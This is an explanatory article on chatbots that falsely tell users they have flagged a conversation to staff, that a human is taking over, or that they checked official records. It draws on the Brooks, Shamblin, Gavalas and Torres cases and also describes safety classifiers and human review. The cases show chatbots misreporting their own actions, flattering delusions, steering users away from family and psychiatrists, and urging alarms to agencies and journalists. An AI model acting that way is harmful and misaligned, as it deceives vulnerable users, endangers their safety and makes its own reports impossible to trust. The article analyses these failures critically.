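# Chatbots' false claims of escalating conversations to staff, authorities or experts

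## Can a chatbot report a conversation to anyone?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT sometimes tell users that they have reported a conversation to the company that runs them, or that a member of staff is about to step in, when neither is true. The best-known case is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Over about 300 hours with ChatGPT in 2025, he came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. When he realised that none of it was real, he typed, "This needs to be reported to open ai immediately." ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI," but it did not do so. Steven Adler went through the transcript, which runs to more than a million words, and published the exchange in *Practical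 tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, part of that time on safety, and knew of no such reporting function. But ChatGPT was so insistent that he began to wonder whether it had gained one since he left. He asked OpenAI, which told him it had not, according to Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

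Brooks's weeks with ChatGPT were a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About half of these users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed at length whether the chatbot was conscious. A major cause of such spirals is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user at the expense of truth.

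Newspapers often call these episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Besides false beliefs, clinical psychosis usually involves symptoms such as hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and trouble functioning. Moore and colleagues therefore prefer "AI delusions", since a delusion is a symptom, not an illness. Even "delusion" may be too strong in some cases. American psychiatrists define delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", but Brooks gave up his beliefs after about three weeks, with some help from a second chatbot, Google's Gemini. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) add in *You're Not Crazy* that it remains unclear how often chatbots bring on a new psychosis and how often they worsen an existing illness.

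### The parts of a chat product

ChatGPT is a system of several programs and some people, though users see a single correspondent. The language model, which writes the replies, is only one of those programs. At each turn it receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any text other software has added, and it produces more text. On its own, it cannot send messages or contact the company's staff.

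Programs other than the chatbot can also monitor a conversation. A safety classifier scores messages for risk and can trigger a warning, a block or human review, in which the developer's staff or contractors read the conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises copies of known files among the company's detection systems. When one of these systems flags an account or a conversation, trained staff assess it in context. The document describes no role for the model that is talking to the user. Separate software can also decide which model answers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which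 work through a problem before they reply.

But a classifier's score does nothing unless somebody connects it to a queue that people read or to a program that steps in. Adler ran the Brooks transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had built with MIT researchers and released publicly. They marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI could have detected the problem but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." His test showed that the tools could detect the pattern, but he was outside the company by then, so his claim about the disconnected signal is an inference.

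Users can also contact OpenAI's support desk, but they have to do so separately from the chat. OpenAI says the desk receives millions of requests a year, and the company is rebuilding the operation around AI, so a user who leaves the chat to look for a person may well reach another automated system first. Brooks reached an automated screener, then got a reply about how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

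### Writing that something happened, and making it happen

For a model to do anything besides write, a developer has to give it tools. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. The programmer's application sends the model a request, together with a list of tools it could use.
2. If the model needs one, it answers with a tool call: a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details.
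3. The application runs the code.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its reply to the user, or makes further calls.

In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a tool named get_weather with "Paris" as the location, and the application returns a temperature of 25. Only after that does the model write that it is 25°C in Paris. Tool use works the same way with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It gives sending an email as an example of an action that a model can describe but needs a tool to perform.

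A reporting function would have to work the same way. A developer would write a tool, perhaps called flag_for_review, that places the conversation in a queue for staff. The model would call the tool, the company's server would add the conversation to the queue, and the model would receive confirmation before telling the user anything. ChatGPT had no such tool when Brooks demanded a report, so its sentence about escalation triggered no action. Brooks had no way to tell, because "I have flagged this" looks the same on the screen whether the model has made a successful tool call or none at all.

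A tool call is not proof either. OpenAI's guide includes sample code for a tool named send_email, which prints the address and message for the programmer and returns the status "sent". It doesn't send an email, as a comment in the code notes. The code is a harmless placeholder for people learning the system, but a model that received that status would very probably tell the user that the email had been sent, and nothing in its input would contradict this. Anthropic explains that a model receives a tool's description and result but not the code that runs in between, so its report of an action can be no more accurate than that result.

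Whether a chatbot can report a conversation therefore depends on the product and on how its owner has set it up. More and more assistants can act outside the chat. Anthropic publishes Claude's standing instructions on a page called *System Prompts*. Under a version from April 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, if a user asks Claude to send a message or post an update, "drafting the content inline is not completing the task." Claude should first search for a connected service that can do the job and, if it finds none, offer the draft for the user to send. It should also not claim to lack access to something until it has searched for a suitable tool. If Claude had access to someone's email account, it could in principle write to a support address or a newspaper, and would be telling the truth if it then said so.

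Users cannot easily check which tools a model has. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, looked into end_conversation, a tool that lets Claude permanently close a chat. The published instructions for Claude Fable 5 mentioned the tool, but those for the next version, Fable 5.1, did not. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the model gave detailed rules for using it and said they came from further instructions that Anthropic does not publish. This explanation is a chatbot's account of its own workings, the same kind of statement that misled Brooks. The older published instructions make it believable in this case, but users would usually have no such text to compare with a chatbot's claim about a reporting tool.

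### What the model can see of the monitoring

Brooks questioned ChatGPT's first answer, writing, "Prove to me you're self reporting." ChatGPT replied that phrases such as "report yourself" and "I'm in distress" automatically set off a high-priority moderation flag, whether or not it marked the chat manually. Landymore reports the exchange in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

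Unlike the promise to escalate, the claim about automatic flags concerns the classifiers rather than the model, so a separate system could have made it true without the model doing anything. But ChatGPT had no way of knowing whether it was true, because a classifier passes its score to other software, and the score never enters the text from which the model writes unless a developer chooses to feed it back. The claim was probably also false. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when disturbing conversations first came to the company's notice that year, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching chats for signs of psychological distress.

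Developers sometimes pass some of their monitoring results to the chatbot. In its instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells the model that it may receive reminders, with names such as cyber_warning and ethics_reminder, because a user's message has triggered a classifier or met some other condition. A reminder is some evidence that an automatic system reacted, but the model still has to be careful because, as Anthropic warns, users can type text that imitates a message from the company. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a comparable feature called "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger and that ChatGPT can draw on in later chats. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

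Neither company says these messages show whether a person has opened the conversation. A model might therefore have evidence that a classifier reacted but no information about human review.

A chatbot without a reporting tool has no more basis for assuring a frightened user that "nobody has seen this" than for claiming to have reported the conversation, because a classifier may already have flagged it and a reviewer may be reading it. The chatbot can accurately say that it cannot file a report, that it has no information about whether anyone else has seen the conversation, and that a user who wants to reach a person should contact support.

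### False reports, false handovers and outward referrals

A *false report* is a chatbot's untrue statement that it has flagged, logged or escalated a conversation to its developer or to an authority. Brooks received several. A *false handover* is a chatbot's untrue statement that a human is taking over the conversation. Unlike a false report, it leads a user who believes it to read the messages that follow as a person's words.

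Both are false statements about actions, and journalists tend to call them lies. Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed the bot "was lying", and Landymore uses the same word. In the ordinary sense, a liar knows the truth and means to hide it, and a transcript cannot show that this is true of a language model. *Confabulation* is the safer term. It means producing a fluent, false account without access to the facts, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. The term comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill gaps in memory with invented events they believe are real. It fits ChatGPT's statements about flags well because the model had no record of flags to consult. It does not explain why a model would claim to have acted when it could admit ignorance.

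Researchers class such statements as *ability misrepresentation*, a broader category that covers any message in which a chatbot claims powers or access it lacks, or actions it did not take. Moore and colleagues built a category of this kind for their 19 logs. It includes claims to have done something physical, promises the chatbot cannot keep (such as keeping information private), overconfidence about things it cannot verify, and limits it wrongly claims to have. Because the category includes much more than false claims about reporting a conversation, its total cannot be used as a count of those claims.

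An *outward referral* is a chatbot's advice that the user contact an outsider, such as an agency, scientist or journalist, about a belief formed in the chat. ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn government bodies, including the National Security Agency (the American electronic intelligence service), about critical security flaws he had supposedly found. A user who follows such advice sends a real message, and a stranger receives a warning about a danger that does not exist. A false report, by contrast, leaves the user believing that a message has been sent when none has. Advice to ring a crisis line or see a doctor is not an outward referral, because it does not depend on the delusion being true.

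Two of the 19 users whom Moore and colleagues studied felt they needed to take their discoveries to authorities. One of them, convinced of having found a way to see into the future, decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot responded with flattery. It is unclear from the published summary whether the chatbot suggested the idea or only praised it.

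## What were users told had been done on their behalf?

### Brooks asks ChatGPT to report itself

By the time Brooks asked for a report, ChatGPT had spent about three weeks assuring him that his discovery was real. In May 2025 he had asked it to explain pi in simple terms, and it answered correctly. They then discussed his idea that numbers can change over time. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and told him that simulations had confirmed it. Brooks kept asking whether any of this was true. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, his lawyers count more than 50 such questions (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint*, 2025). Once he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in "some role playing loop". It said it was not, and falsely claimed that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys", the secret numbers that protect encrypted messages.

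After Brooks wrote to security agencies and got no answer, ChatGPT also told him that surveillance by at least one of them was "now probable", though it had no information about any agency's surveillance.

After Gemini put the chance that his discoveries were real at "approaching 0%", Brooks confronted ChatGPT. It defended the theory at first, then conceded, "You deserved more verification and less confidence." Late on 24 May it wrote a long message describing what the three weeks had been like for him, including the skipped meals, the calls to national security agencies and the wait for a reply. His lawyers argue that such messages show that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of his state. But ChatGPT was working from what Brooks had typed, and its summary is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI had read it.

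Brooks now wanted somebody there to read it. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, quotes Adler's explanation that Brooks was trying to get the chatbot's behaviour fixed for other users. He was asking the chatbot to file an ordinary complaint with its manufacturer.

ChatGPT first promised to escalate the conversation "right now" and added that the matter "will be logged, reviewed, and taken seriously." At this point the claim was mostly about the future, so a generous reader could take it as a clumsy statement of intent.

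ChatGPT told Brooks that, besides the automatic flag his words had supposedly set off, it had "triggered that manually as well". ChatGPT had no tool for raising a flag itself.

Then came a full status report, which opened with thanks to Brooks for asking and an offer to explain "exactly where things stand". In it, ChatGPT claimed that:

- several critical flags had gone in from within the session;
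- reports had reached OpenAI's Trust & Safety and Policy teams, both automatically and manually;
- the whole conversation was in a log, "marked for human review as a high-severity incident";
- the incident involved psychological harm, false technical validation, unsafe real-world instruction, systemic misrepresentation, and a distressed user's calls for accountability;
- staff would next go through the session by hand.

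Accounts differ on which of these answers followed Brooks's demand, "Prove to me you're self reporting." Landymore and Wilkins present the answer about automatic flags as the reply. Tech Justice Law Project places that answer in a separate conversation and gives the status report as the reply. In both accounts, Brooks asked for proof and got a more detailed assertion.

Much of the status report was accurate. It fairly described what had happened to Brooks. ChatGPT had validated bad mathematics, encouraged him to take it to other people and misrepresented what it could do, and he was in distress. All of that was in the conversation, so the model could summarise it. OpenAI also has a Trust & Safety team, but ChatGPT invented the flags, the severity rating and the pending review that supposedly connected the incident to that team. Brooks would have found the message right on every point he was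 able to check.

He had another reason to believe it, because ChatGPT had just admitted to misleading him and people tend to take a confession as a sign that the speaker is now telling the truth. But the confession came from the same process as the earlier flattery and the later false reports, and it made neither more reliable.

### Adler's question to OpenAI

Adler read all this months later, with Brooks's permission. He reasonably wondered whether ChatGPT had gained a reporting function since he left OpenAI. He had announced his departure in January 2025, the conversation took place in May, and a company can give its chatbot a new tool at any time. Brooks, who had never worked at OpenAI, had been asking the chatbot, but even a former employee like Adler could settle the question only by asking the company.

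OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had not escalated the conversation, which leaves open whether some classifier reacted to Brooks's messages. Wilkins writes that in reality "nothing had happened", which goes a little beyond the evidence. Adler established only that ChatGPT had sent nothing and could not have detected anything other systems had sent.

The confirmation also has only one source, an exchange between Adler and OpenAI. Nolan has it from Adler, and Brooks's lawyers, who write that OpenAI "later confirmed" the point, cite Adler's post in their footnote. There is still little reason to doubt it, since OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute Adler's findings when Nolan asked about them.

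The spokesperson replied, "These interactions were with an earlier version of ChatGPT." The spokesperson said the company had since improved its responses to people in distress by directing users to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks in long sessions. These changes may well help someone in Brooks's position, but none of them is aimed at false claims of escalation. A chatbot could recommend a doctor and a break and still falsely claim to have alerted the safety team.

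Adler also suggested why people believe such messages. He told Nolan that users know AI makes mistakes but hope that "there are like humans watching the system" and catching the worst cases. A chatbot's false claim to have escalated a conversation seems to confirm that hope. The only reports OpenAI is known to have received from Brooks were the emails he wrote to its support desk himself.

### The promised human in Zane Shamblin's chats

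Brooks's reports were supposed to lead to a later review that he would not see. Six weeks after Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it told another user that a person was joining him immediately.

Zane Shamblin was 23 and had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died by suicide on 25 July 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, and the *Amended Complaint* (2026) by their lawyers, The Lanier Law Firm, quotes his chats at length. *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*, by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera for CNN, is a separate account based on nearly 70 pages of messages from his last hours and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages.

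Shamblin had used ChatGPT since October 2023, at first for computer science coursework. When he asked that November how it was going, it replied that it was "just a computer program" and had no feelings. By the summer of 2025 it was writing to him in his own slang, as a friend would. On 2 June he told it he had been having suicidal thoughts. In a conversation of almost four hours, it mentioned the suicide hotline twice. It also told him he mattered to it, and that this was "not outta some ai script".

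People did reach him once that month, after his parents saw on 17 June that his phone had not moved for days and asked the police to check on him. Officers found him at his flat and waited while he rang his parents, which was the last time his parents heard his voice.

On 4 July he wrote to ChatGPT about ignoring his family's messages and no longer wanting to exist. It answered, "i'm letting a human take over from here". It said this person was trained to support people through such moments and told him to "hang tight".

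Shamblin typed "mic check", apparently to see if anyone was there, and then asked, "can you do that?" ChatGPT replied, "nah, man – i can't do that myself", and explained that the message popped up automatically when a conversation got heavy. No human had taken over. According to the family's lawyers, ChatGPT then encouraged him to keep talking to it instead of seeking help elsewhere.

So Shamblin, unlike Brooks, got a straight answer to the main question the first time he asked. But the correction came with a new claim about how the product worked, and it is unclear whether that one was true. There are two possibilities:

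- **OpenAI's safety software inserted a stock message.** ChatGPT would then have been right to call it automatic. The false promise would have been the company's own wording, and "confabulation" would be the wrong term for it.
- **The language model wrote the message itself.** In that case the talk of an automatic pop-up was a second invention, made up to explain the first.

The family's lawyers lean towards the first reading when they write of a "broken pop-up message", and Kuznia and colleagues also describe a safety feature that was activated. But the message greeted Shamblin by name and was almost all in the lower-case style that ChatGPT used with him, which would be odd in a company's stock text. The same phrase about a human taking over appeared again three weeks later in a different conversation, which would fit either a stock message or a model that had picked up the phrase in training.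 OpenAI did not explain in its statement to CNN where the message came from.

The evidence that no handover function existed is also weaker than the complaint makes it sound. The lawyers write that there was no such functionality "according to ChatGPT", but the chatbot had proved unreliable about its own design with Brooks. The conversation itself is better evidence, because Shamblin tested the promise within moments and it was the chatbot that answered. The safeguards that OpenAI described to CNN that autumn also suggest that there was no such function. They included wider access to crisis hotlines, a switch to safer models for sensitive conversations, and reminders to take breaks, but no way for a member of staff to join the chat.

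On the night he died, Shamblin told ChatGPT over more than four hours that he meant to end his life, and towards the end he sent it a farewell several times. The lawyers count five replies in a row that again promised him a human. Only one gave the number of the American suicide and crisis line, 988. The lawyers say that ChatGPT notified no one. Kuznia and colleagues report that the first of these promises was also the first response from any safety feature that night, and that the hotline number came in the next reply. Tech Justice Law, which also represents the family, says that the lawsuit includes a transcript of this last conversation, so OpenAI and the court can check the count.

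A user can reach a real person through a hotline number, but he has to ring it himself. A handover message tells him that somebody else has already acted and that he need only wait. By the time Shamblin received such a message, he also had reason to distrust it, because ChatGPT had told him on 4 July that it could not make such a handover.

OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and told CNN that it was reviewing the court filings. It also said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to better recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

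### Gemini and the number plate

The evidence for a third case, involving Google's Gemini, is much weaker. Fortune (2026) reports that Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. The suit alleges that Gemini led Jonathan through escalating delusions and sent him on a mission to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport, and that he afterwards killed himself.

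In one exchange from the complaint, quoted by International Business Times UK, Gemini claimed to have consulted official records after Gavalas sent it a photograph he had taken of a black SUV's number plate. "Plate received. Running it now," Gemini replied, and then told him that the vehicle was one from "the Miami operation". Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims* reports that Gemini responded as if it were searching a live police database and said that the car belonged to a Department of Homeland Security surveillance team that had followed him home. The complaint also alleges that Gemini claimed to have broken into a file server at the department's Miami office.

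These false lookups belong to the wider category of ability misrepresentation. They are not false reports or false handovers, since Gemini did not claim to have alerted anyone or to be bringing anyone in. In one respect they go further than what ChatGPT told Brooks, because a false lookup gives the user a finding immediately instead of leaving him waiting for a response, as a false report does. If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas now had what looked like official confirmation that government agents were outside his home.

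Like the status report that Brooks received, the plate exchange also combined something real with something invented. Gemini can read a number plate in a photograph, and Gavalas could see that it had read this one correctly, but he had no way to check the registration record. The family's lawyers make a related argument about the conversations as a whole, that Gemini tied invented storylines to real companies, people and places.

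Gavalas, like Brooks, is said to have asked whether it was all roleplay. Gemini allegedly called his doubt a "classic dissociation response". Yet Gemini also told Brooks that his discoveries were almost certainly not real. Brooks had described his theory to it afresh, whereas Gavalas, on his family's account, asked from inside a story that Gemini had been telling him for some time. The contrast suggests that a user who wants a reality check should ask for it outside the conversation he doubts, though two cases, one of them only alleged, are weak evidence.

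All of this comes from one side of a lawsuit. International Business Times UK and Insurance Business both rely on the complaint, so their agreement confirms only what the lawyers wrote. The quotations may be exact but lack important context, such as whether Gavalas had earlier asked Gemini to play a part in a story, and what it told him before and after the exchange about the plate.

In a statement that CBS News also carried, Google replied that it was reviewing all the claims in the lawsuit. It said that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". It also said that Gemini had told Gavalas that it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google's account and the family's could both be true, because a person who knows that he is talking to an AI may still believe that it has access to police records. He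 may even find that easier to believe of Google's software than of a human stranger.

### The cases side by side

The three men had very different chances of catching the false claims. Shamblin's was the easiest to test, because a human who had taken over the conversation should have been able to answer him, and he tested it within moments. Brooks could watch for a reply from OpenAI, but silence would have proved little, since the company could have reviewed his conversation without telling him. A private citizen has almost no way to find out whether a car belongs to a federal surveillance team.

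The two ChatGPT cases should not count as independent evidence about chatbots in general. Both complaints name the same model, GPT-4o, and the conversations took place within about two months of each other. Some lawyers represent both Brooks and Shamblin's parents, and they naturally quote the messages that help their clients. The quotations are well supported, because Adler and the CNN journalists read the chats independently of the courts.

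| Case | What the chatbot claimed | What was true | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Brooks, ChatGPT, May 2025 | It had flagged the conversation, and staff would review it as a "high-severity incident" | ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether other systems had raised a flag | Full transcript, read by Adler; OpenAI's answer to him |
| Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT, 4 July 2025 | A trained human was taking over | Nobody took over, and ChatGPT said when asked that it could not do this | Excerpt, quoted by the family's lawyers and by Kuznia and colleagues |
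| Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT, 25 July 2025 | The same promise, five times by the lawyers' count | Nobody took over; the lawyers state that ChatGPT notified no one | Full transcript of the last conversation, included in the lawsuit |
| Jonathan Gavalas, Gemini, 2025 | It had checked a number plate and traced the car to a government surveillance team | The family's lawyers say that Gemini made this up | Allegation, from press accounts of the complaint |

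## Whom did chatbots tell users to contact, and what happened when they did?

### A confession and a call to the press

ChatGPT told Brooks that it had taken his complaint to OpenAI. It told Eugene Torres to complain to OpenAI himself and to contact newspapers. Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, started using ChatGPT in 2024 to make spreadsheets, according to Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*. He later asked it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion controlled by an outside intelligence. ChatGPT replied that he was a "Breaker", a soul planted in a false world to wake up others inside it, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*.

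Most of what is publicly known about Torres comes from Kashmir Hill's June 2025 investigation in the New York Times. According to Gizmodo's retelling, *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media*, ChatGPT advised him to stop taking his anti-anxiety medication, take ketamine and stop talking to his friends and family. When he asked whether he could fly if he jumped from a 19-storey building, it told him he could if he "truly, wholly believed" it.

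Torres eventually accused the chatbot of lying, and it agreed. It admitted to manipulating him and claimed that it had tried to "break" 12 other people in the same way and had succeeded. It urged him to expose the scheme by alerting OpenAI and the press, and it named Hill as someone to contact.

Torres had good reason to believe the first part of this confession, because he could scroll up and see the bad advice. He had no way to check the claim about the 12 others, and neither did ChatGPT, which had no access to other people's conversations. Any truth in the claim was coincidental, though other people, including Brooks, were having similar conversations that spring.

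The confession also left Torres with a mission, which was now to expose a plot rather than wake others from a false world.

John Gruber (2025), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, objected to Hill's article on the day it appeared. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them. That is a fair question about where the beliefs began, but it matters less for the referral, because the recommendation of a particular reporter came from ChatGPT whether or not it caused the delusions.

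### The people who got the messages

ChatGPT also sent users other than Torres to Hill. According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, she said it had repeatedly suggested her to people in distress or caught up in conspiracy thinking. It described her as "empathetic" and "grounded", and as someone who had researched AI personally and "might actually hold space for the truth behind this, not just the headline."

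ChatGPT recommended Hill for her sympathy, but somebody with an extraordinary claim needs a reader who is hard to convince. The phrase "the truth behind this" also implies that there is one. Hill turned out to be a good choice because investigative reporters check claims, a reason ChatGPT did not give. The Times interviewed several users and their families, then published a story about what ChatGPT was doing to people rather than the plot it had described.

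Gizmodo reports that other journalists and experts received messages from people who wanted to blow the whistle on something a chatbot had told them. ChatGPT sent some of these users to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He is an obvious contact for a user whose chatbot has just claimed to be conscious or to have been breaking people. Yudkowsky suggested to the Times that OpenAI might have primed ChatGPT to go along with such users by optimising it for engagement.

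It is hard to say how common these referrals were, because Hill and Yudkowsky know only about the people who wrote to them, not those who ignored the advice. Some who wrote may also have thought of the recipient themselves, with the chatbot only encouraging them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other company leaders received "an influx of puzzling emails" in March 2025. The senders said that they had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT, that it understood them as no person ever had, and that it was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Nothing in the article suggests that ChatGPT told them to write to Altman, so these emails, too, may not have resulted from chatbot referrals.

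A sudden run of emails about the mysteries of the universe, all crediting ChatGPT, was one of the first signs that something had gone wrong with it. A single such email would have been of little use to anyone, and only OpenAI was in a position to see them all. Brooks asked his question about pi in early May, after those emails had arrived. The agencies he later wrote to received a message from a stranger in Ontario and had no similar messages to compare it with.

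### Brooks warns the authorities

Brooks was a recruiter and knew how to find and contact strangers. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) gives the fullest account of how he used that skill. By mid-May, ChatGPT had told him that their theory could break the encryption that banks and governments depend on. "You just showed it can be broken," it wrote. It then told him to alert Public Safety Canada, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the National Security Agency. Tech Justice Law Project reports that he also contacted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets American encryption standards.

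On 15 May, nine days after the question about pi, Brooks wrote to officials and attached "disclosure packages" that ChatGPT had prepared. He also messaged cryptographers across North America on LinkedIn. He said in one message that his system "has successfully breached standardized post-quantum cryptographic algorithms", the newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers.

ChatGPT also suggested that Brooks add a new title to his LinkedIn profile so that people would take him seriously. The title was "independent cryptography researcher" in Milton's account and "independent security researcher" in that of Brooks's lawyers. Brooks had not graduated from high school and had no training in computer science. A cryptographer who looked him up would therefore have found a credential that came from the same chatbot as the theory, the supposed evidence and the emails.

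Brooks has since said that the chatbot "set me on a world-saving mission". The tone of the transcripts that CTV News obtained, and that CP24 (2025) quotes, supports his account. ChatGPT told him that "the implications are real and urgent" and that "you should not walk away from this".

Only one person answered. Two days after the first messages, a cryptography expert sent Brooks some puzzles to crack with his new theory, then stopped replying.

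The puzzles were a very good response. They took the expert little effort, and a method that really breaks codes should be able to solve a puzzle whose solution somebody already knows. But someone had to check the answers, and once the expert stopped replying, only ChatGPT was left to do it. Brooks could not do the mathematics himself, and ChatGPT had been reporting success on cryptographic puzzles for days. It is unclear what, if anything, Brooks sent back.

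When the agencies did not reply, ChatGPT told Brooks that people were not responding because of how "serious" the discoveries were. On 17 May it added that a security agency was probably watching him. Brooks started peeking through his curtains before he went outside, and he scanned the drop-off line at his youngest son's school for agents.

There is no sign that any agency read Brooks's emails or watched him. Agencies will almost never answer a stranger who falsely claims to have broken modern encryption, and may well not answer one whose claim is true, so their silence was slight evidence against his claim. ChatGPT treated it as evidence in favour. It would have treated a worried reply from the National Security Agency the same way, so the agencies could have given Brooks a reason to stop only by writing to say that the theory was wrong. ChatGPT also used the silence as a reason for him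 to write again, saying he had a "moral obligation" to escalate.

Eighteen days after the question about pi, ChatGPT suggested applying the theory to radio patterns from deep space, and then claimed to have decoded one. Brooks emailed and phoned experts in the field, including the astronomer Jill Tarter, a former director of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence. He also tried dozens of junior researchers. Again nobody replied, but this time it bothered him, and he found the earlier explanation less convincing. He could understand a famous scientist ignoring him, but he thought some junior researcher would surely want to see a message from aliens.

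On 24 May Brooks went to Gemini for the check that ended the spiral. If Milton's dates are exact, the search for aliens began that same day and the astronomers had had only hours to answer, so Brooks reached the right conclusion on very thin evidence. Still, he now interpreted the lack of replies as most people would, and he had done so without the chatbot's help.

Brooks received his fullest answer from any institution after the delusion was over, when he sent OpenAI a formal complaint. Unlike his earlier messages to outsiders, the complaint was about something that had actually happened. After several automatic responses, he got an email that appeared to come from a human member of the support staff. It acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement".

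In another of Milton's cases, an AI companion persuaded Joe Alary, from the Toronto district of Etobicoke, that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. He spent five months and more than $25,000 on computing equipment for it and hired programmers in the United States to build it an interface. When he sent them his work, they found that he had been saving over the same file day after day, and that it held only meaningless blocks of pseudo-code. Alary then gave up the project. Milton does not suggest that the chatbot told him to hire anyone, and the programmers were not there to judge his physics. But they had to open the file to do their job, whereas an official can delete a stranger's email unread.

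### Referrals in chat logs and tests

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users, which provide a rough check on these stories. Two of the users felt a need to take a discovery to the authorities, among whom the researchers count the media and scientific institutions. One was the user who decided to notify space agencies. The other believed they had found a new branch of mathematics, and the chatbot compared them to geniuses.

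The figure of two in 19 doesn't measure how often chatbots told users to contact someone, because the theme covers what users felt they had to do, and none of the study's 28 message codes covers a chatbot's advice to contact somebody about a discovery. Some participants had told their stories to journalists before joining the study, so these two cases may not be independent of the press reports.

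The logs contain more evidence of how chatbots prepared users for other people's reactions. Moore and colleagues found that in 3.6 percent of their messages, the chatbots claimed that other people admired the user or would do so. One told a user to expect to be interviewed, "Monitored (a little)", validated, trusted and then "probably heavily recruited". A user who was told this could use it to explain why an agency had not replied.

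A chatbot can also discount the answers users get from outsiders. One user showed a chatbot articles and accounts from personal contacts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and treated the disagreement as a reason for fear, persuading the user that they were in "danger" for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". This user lost the benefit of looking outside the chat, as Brooks did when ChatGPT told him that the officials who hadn't replied were probably watching him.

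A chatbot can make this kind of referral in its first reply. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested five models on messages written for a fictional deluded user. When GPT-4o was given a message about the user's belief that his reflection was a malevolent entity, at the start of a new conversation, it accepted that the entity existed and suggested contacting a paranormal investigator.

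The researchers used the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which preceded the more flattering versions of 2025, and collected one response to each prompt. The advice to contact a paranormal investigator therefore doesn't show how often the model responds this way, but it does show that such advice can occur without a long shared history. Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, also told the user the haunting was real, but gave him a task to do alone, which was to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards.

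GPT-4o's choice of the investigator looks less random given its response to another message. After 50 turns of conversation about living in a simulation, the user raised the possibility of hiding these beliefs from his psychiatrist. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and called the chat "a sanctuary" where he could explore without fear of being misunderstood. So it helped him avoid a psychiatrist who would question his premise and suggested an investigator who would probably share it.

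ChatGPT told Torres to drop his friends and family, and later to write to reporters he had never met. When Brooks's older brother visited and told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT said, "You don't need him to believe you," and offered to help write a simple, "undeniable" version of the discovery for the brother. Meanwhile, it was also urging Brooks to contact people who knew nothing about him. A cryptographer on LinkedIn could see a job title but not that Brooks was barely eating or sleeping, as his brother could.

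### What makes a referral sound

At one point Brooks wrote to ChatGPT, which he called Lawrence, "I need human help, Lawrence. It's all too much," and added that he had lost his mind. According to Milton, ChatGPT complimented him until he had goosebumps. A doctor, a crisis line or his brother would have been a sound referral.

A sound referral is still good advice if the user's belief turns out to be false, and the ones ChatGPT gave him were not. A man who thinks that his reflection is an evil being should see a doctor whether or not he is right, but he needs a paranormal investigator only if he is right. Warning the National Security Agency about broken encryption is pointless if the encryption is intact. To apply this test, a chatbot only has to check whether its advice depends on the belief being true. It doesn't have to diagnose anybody or settle whether the belief is true.

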